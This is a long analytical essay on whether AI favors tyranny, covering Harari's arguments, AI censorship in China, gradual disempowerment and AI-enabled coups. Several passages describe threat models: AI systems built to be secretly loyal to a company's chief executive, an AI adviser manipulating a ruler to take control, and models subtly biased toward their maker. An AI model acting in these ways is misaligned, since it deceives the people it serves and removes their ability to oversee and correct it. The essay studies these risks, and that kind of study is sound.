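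Law, whose essay appeared in a Carnegie Endowment series, thinks this remedy has limits. People inside China use homophones, puns and euphemisms that differ from the language on Western platforms, and foreign workers hired to produce sensitive examples often lack the cultural knowledge to imitate them. He adds that, in academic simulations, imported data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since a model can improve substantially and still miss some kinds of content. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded speech there.

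One of Law's own examples shows that a blind spot can be short-lived. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. The topic briefly filled Chinese social media before officials suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that a joke about immortality vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague. Old posts could not have prepared a model for that conversation, but once officials noticed it, they could block the words more easily than they could block a blank sheet of paper, which has none.

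Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley who examined a leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to censor, told TechCrunch that such a model would make information control considerably more efficient and fine-grained. Newer models may also need fewer local examples, because they learn from text in many languages and their training data may already include some of the uncensored material that Yang had to add. But language is still a barrier because, as Yang notes, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most Chinese text comes from a controlled internet.

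Censorship software can be useful without being especially accurate. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, which shares its title with the study on facial recognition, examined a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and they concluded that it was mainly good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Fear also helps a ruler keep control. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they believe that the state sees everything. The bluff makes control easier, but it also produces the false data that Yang describes, and it weakens each time people see the system fail.

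One of Farrell's readers objected that this need not worry Beijing much, because the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants and may not need good data on what people think. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects bad data to bring down the Communist Party, but it does little to support Harari's argument, because a regime that can manage without accurate AI does not depend on it to survive.

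### Can a ruler steer what people think?

Harari thinks bots that exploit each person's fears may often make harsh methods unnecessary. Once somebody can manipulate the human heart "reliably, cheaply, and at scale", he writes, democratic politics will become "an emotional puppet show".

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked two specialists on Chinese censorship and propaganda, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, a similar question: whether a government could learn enough about each citizen to send the right propaganda at the right moment and keep that person from joining a protest. Roberts said that studies of such targeting had not so far shown huge effects. But she said the studies might have been too small, or targeting might work on a few important people even if it does little on average.

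Her answer counts against Harari's puppet show scenario, in which bots control voters by learning what each of them fears. It is less reassuring about dictatorships, where the few people who matter may be the ones who would have organized a protest.

Roberts sees a lot of evidence that AI is good at persuasion even without targeting, perhaps better than human writers, though she wonders whether people will learn to discount what it writes. Pan doubts that the effects found in experiments will appear in real elections, because people have limited attention and many sources of information, and all the parties would use the same tools. She recognizes that her argument depends on competition. If people relied on a few models to understand the world, whoever controlled those models would have a lot of influence. Roberts notes that China can block ChatGPT and control the models available at home,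 so most people there will use DeepSeek.

Harari's manipulation claim is therefore more convincing for existing dictatorships than for the democracies he was worried about. Even in a dictatorship, a ruler would have trouble checking whether the persuasion had worked, because citizens who fear the state may claim to agree with it, whereas participants in an experiment can usually admit that they have not changed their minds.

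### The obedient machine

These methods strengthen a ruler only if the AI does what he wants. In 2018 Harari called AI "a tool and a weapon" and thought it would probably always obey its masters. An obedient AI would be very valuable to a dictator, who otherwise depends on policemen, informants and soldiers with interests of their own. Roberts similarly says that automated surveillance could reduce a government's reliance on people whose incentives differ from its own.

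By the time he published *Nexus* (2024), Harari had reversed this premise. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he says AI "is not a tool. It's an agent". A printing press cannot decide which books to print, but an AI can make such decisions and may eventually design other AIs. He now thinks dictators should be terrified of it. He argues that subordinates overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. An AI adviser would be a subordinate far more powerful than the ruler. To control the whole state, it would need to manipulate only one person, often a paranoid one, whereas power in a democracy is spread among many people and institutions.

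The Roman comparison supports only part of this. Ambitious generals wanted the throne, but an AI would need a goal of its own, or secret instructions from somebody else, to have a reason to take control. Secret instructions are compatible with obedience, since a model could obey the company that built it while deceiving the ruler who bought it. Modern autocrats also have more to fear from crowds than emperors did, as the revolution in Tunisia showed.

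Harari's new argument is also in tension with his old one about voters. If bots could manipulate millions of people reliably and cheaply, as he wrote in 2018, a democracy would gain little protection from the fact that many people must be persuaded. Research on targeting so far suggests that mass manipulation is difficult, which would make democracies safer and strengthen his warning to dictators. Either way, citizens would gain little if an AI captured their dictator, because the cameras and files would still be there.

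In the interview, Harari still presents his original fear, that AI could decisively favor centralized networks, as a prominent hypothesis. On this view, what failed in the Soviet Union with people at the center might work with AI there. But he adds an objection missing from the 2018 essay, which is that AI makes mistakes too. He predicts that a "Leninist AI" would sooner or later make terrible ones, with no mechanism to correct them. A dictator who has silenced his critics would have to rely on the AI to report its own errors.

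## Does economic irrelevance lead to political weakness? The essay in the debate on concentrated power

Surveillance and censorship help a ruler suppress resistance. Harari's argument about jobs concerns how much that resistance would still harm him. He links economic value to political power in a single sentence, suggesting that those whose work is no longer worth anything "might also come to lose their political power". Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

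1. AI learns to do most cognitive work, as earlier machines took over manual work.
2. Employers stop paying for many people's labour.
3. Rulers have shared power with ordinary people largely because they needed their work, taxes and military service.
4. Once rulers can do without these, they have less reason to share power, and people have less to withhold in protest.

Harari focuses mostly on steps 1 and 2. He touches on step 3 only when he says that the masses of the twentieth century tried to use their vital role in the economy to gain political power. He never explains why rulers gave in, and later writers have mostly tried to answer that question.

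### From chess to other jobs

The evidence for step 1 comes from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers played better than computers alone for several years. Then, in December 2017, Google's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won a world computer championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It had taught itself in four hours by playing against itself, while Stockfish drew on centuries of human chess experience. Harari calls chess the canary in the coal mine and suggests that teams of people and AI in policing, medicine and banking may also lose their advantage over computers alone.

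The match is a slightly odd choice of evidence, because both players were programs and the result cannot show whether a human partner would have helped either of them. It does show that a program could do without everything people had learned about the game, which is arguably more worrying. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and see how well it did each time. Police work offers no such practice, because people disagree about what counts as success and mistakes hurt someone.

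Harari cautiously predicted that human intelligence would far exceed computer intelligence in numerous fields for "at least" a few more decades. Eight years later, that timeline looks much too slow for intellectual work. By December 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Numerous fields" is vague, so the forecast may still hold for some of them. But Harari also expected computers to take over routine work before work that demands high intelligence, and progress in mathematics and programming suggests that automation doesn't always follow that order.

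An AI that can do a job does not automatically replace the person who has it. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the full automation of labour even odds until 2116. Both dates now look late, but the gap between them means that either the researchers expected a very long delay between capable machines and their use throughout the economy, or they answered two similar questions inconsistently.

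Evidence from the labour market doesn't clearly support Harari yet. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reports early studies in which language models brought less skilled workers closer to the level of better trained ones, whereas Harari feared that new jobs would demand expertise an unemployed labourer lacks. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite the machines introduced in that time.

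Good wages in the next few years would not refute Harari, though. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Hadshar explains that wages could rise because tasks that only people can do may become bottlenecks, and so very valuable for a time. Workers might therefore feel most secure, and see least reason to demand new protections, shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

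### Why states need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues supply most of what Harari left out of step 3. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without a coup. They give two reasons why governments and economies serve people tolerably well. First, people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, governments and companies need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections.

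They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. A country that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. AI could weaken this dependence. If it produced most of the country's income, the government would no longer need healthy and productive citizens for revenue, and if it ran the police and the army, there would be no officers who could refuse orders.

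Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it hardly taxes its citizens, they have less reason to take part in politics, and it can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on the profits of AI companies might become similarly indifferent to everyone else.

The comparison with oil states is useful but imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so such income seems to do less damage where institutions are already strong. Oil states still need human soldiers and police, but AI could replace them and so make rulers less dependent on people than oil has. On the other hand, many oil states own their oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government funded by taxes on those companies would depend heavily on them instead of on its citizens. A country without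 such companies might lose the taxes its workers pay and get little in return.

Step 3 also has counterexamples. Enslaved people were vital to many economies but had no political power, so economic value is not enough to secure it. Economic value does not seem strictly necessary either, since politicians court pensioners, who mostly do not work and many of whom live largely on money from the state. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, many of them their own children, in states that still depend on human labour. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that dependence in general is hard to notice because it has never been absent. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that nobody has direct evidence of what would happen without that dependence.

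Competition between states could push even reluctant governments in this direction. A country that insists on human officials, officers and managers may fall behind one that lets AI do the work. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Harari's argument about efficiency did not explain why a democracy that performs worse than its rivals would become a tyranny. Competition supplies a reason, because such a democracy might copy its rivals to keep up and, in doing so, cut its citizens out of decisions.

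The two accounts differ about who ends up in charge. Harari expects a small elite that owns obedient machines. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to AI systems that no human really directs, and they doubt that ownership would protect the rich for long. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

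All of this depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Hadshar accepts this condition. AI has improved since December 2025, when she told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that if it stayed at its current level forever, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind.

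### With or without a coup

Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, is mainly concerned with people who use AI to gain power over other people. She notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many others that it is at least acceptable, but a small group with enough AI workers could do it without persuading them.

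Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex AI, to illustrate how this could happen gradually. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The American government, afraid of China, puts the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another AI company, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology and subtly favor its interests, predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

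*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, concerns the more direct route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Her later profile outlines several ways this could happen. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. An AI company could build systems that appear normal but are secretly loyal to its chief executive, and sell them to the government. A country or company with superior hackers could take over or disable many military systems at once.

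A coup might need only a small force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Plotters can succeed with so few because the rest of the army fails to organize against them, and AI might help plotters stop the army from organizing. But Hadshar also observes that mature democracies almost never have coups, so these cases don't show that one is likely in Washington or London.

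A coup of this kind could succeed in a country where nearly everyone still has a job, because the plotters only have to replace soldiers and officials. Economic irrelevance would matter more after the coup. In 1920 a general strike helped to defeat the Kapp Putsch in Berlin within days. Workers whom nobody needed could not apply that pressure, so Hadshar expects strikes and uprisings to be ineffective once machines do all the economic and military work.

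In practice, the two routes may be hard to tell apart. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about Hadshar's article, considers the view that seizures of power are the most important route, since one person would have difficulty ending up in charge without a seizure. But it leaves open whether to intervene late, when the seizure is obvious, or early, when it looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

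### Would votes still count?

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, raised the objection that people who spent decades winning the vote will hardly give it up because a machine has taken their job. Political rights rest on law, organization and a deep change in what people consider acceptable, and all of these might outlast workers' bargaining power.

Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably keep its elections, but she described how they could stop mattering. In her scenario, political parties choose candidates using biased automated systems run by big technology companies, so the chosen candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The scenario is a more detailed version of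 Harari's facade of free voting.

This answer concedes a lot, because in Hadshar's story the loss of power comes from companies controlling who can stand for office and what voters hear. Unemployment makes this easier, but without that control, unemployed voters could still find and elect someone who promised to break up the companies. The argument from lost jobs to lost power therefore also has to assume that those who own the AI can capture elections, and the evidence on mass manipulation is too mixed to take that for granted.

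Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection differently, doubting that one healthy institution can rescue another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves the economic problem, but citizens then depend on the state for money, and it no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies can also influence the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its wealth to shape law and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues are right that checks and balances can fail in these ways. But pensioners already depend on the state and have kept their votes, so dependence alone does not show that citizens will lose political power.

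The objection looks weakest on enforcement. A court can order a president to leave office, but today officials, police and soldiers have to carry out the order, and they may side with the court. If AI systems replace them, the law will be enforced only if the systems obey it over the person who commands them. That would depend much more on how the systems were trained than on whether the public has jobs.

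Hadshar also sees reasons for hope. Most people who are powerful today would lose out if a tiny group took control, so they have a strong interest in preventing it. AI tools that help large numbers of people coordinate might also give the majority more power than it has ever had, though she warns that plotters could use the same tools.

### The essay's documented influence

These arguments closely resemble Harari's, but the documents do not show that he inspired them. Kulveit and colleagues cite neither the essay nor any of his books. His name appears in their reference list only as a co-author of a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hadshar's profile does not mention him. She refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, for the idea that governments could lose their incentive to represent citizens.

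Some of these writers may have read the essay or absorbed its ideas from others, but they could also have drawn the connection between a government's income and its citizens' power from older work. The book Kulveit and colleagues cite on rentier states dates from 1987, and Tilly's from 1990.

Summerfield and colleagues cite the essay, but only for one word. Their review, which has 23 authors, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, says commentators have speculated that AI intrinsically favors "turn-key authoritarianism" or even "tyranny". It cites Harari's essay for "tyranny", while "turn-key authoritarianism" comes from a report that Farrell, his persistent critic, wrote with Bruce Schneier. The review cites Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* for the historical claim that twentieth-century technology favored decentralized societies, although that claim is central to Harari's argument. The citation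 shows that the essay had become a standard reference for the worry that AI favors tyranny, but the review does not build on its reasoning.

The clearest and best-documented effect of *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* was to prompt a rebuttal, the *Foreign Affairs* article on authoritarian AI. Farrell, who wrote the article with two co-authors, complained that the essay had distorted debate since 2018 and assigned it to students. Speaking only for himself, he said he wrote the article because he was vexed that someone on the internet, namely Harari, was wrong. He also said that Yang had arrived at a similar argument independently, so the experiment on Chinese censorship cannot be credited to the essay.

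### From owning data to sharing computing power

Harari's most practical proposal was to regulate the ownership of data, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hadshar takes it up. Attention has moved to computing power as its importance has grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, proposes distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Focusing on data centers also avoids a difficulty Harari raised, that data are easy to copy and move, because data centers stay in place and inspectors can find them.

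Hadshar acknowledges that wider access to dangerous capabilities could allow more people to use them to make biological weapons. She would share the best AI widely where that is safe, and otherwise give it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. She also wants developers to train AI to follow the law and auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. Unlike rules about data ownership, these proposals address the problem of enforcement.

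Harari's worry about governments becoming too powerful also applies to the newer proposals. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if a government tried to misuse them, and that an audit for hidden loyalties would remove that protection too.

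Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures suited to a slower danger. They would track how many important decisions companies leave to AI, require human oversight of critical ones, restrict AI systems from owning assets and tax the revenue they generate. They also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries that adopted such rules on their own might also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the states where people have the least say.

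Harari's vaguest advice, to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralized processing, addresses this last problem directly. If involving its people also made a country richer, it would not have to choose between prosperity and self-government. But in 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
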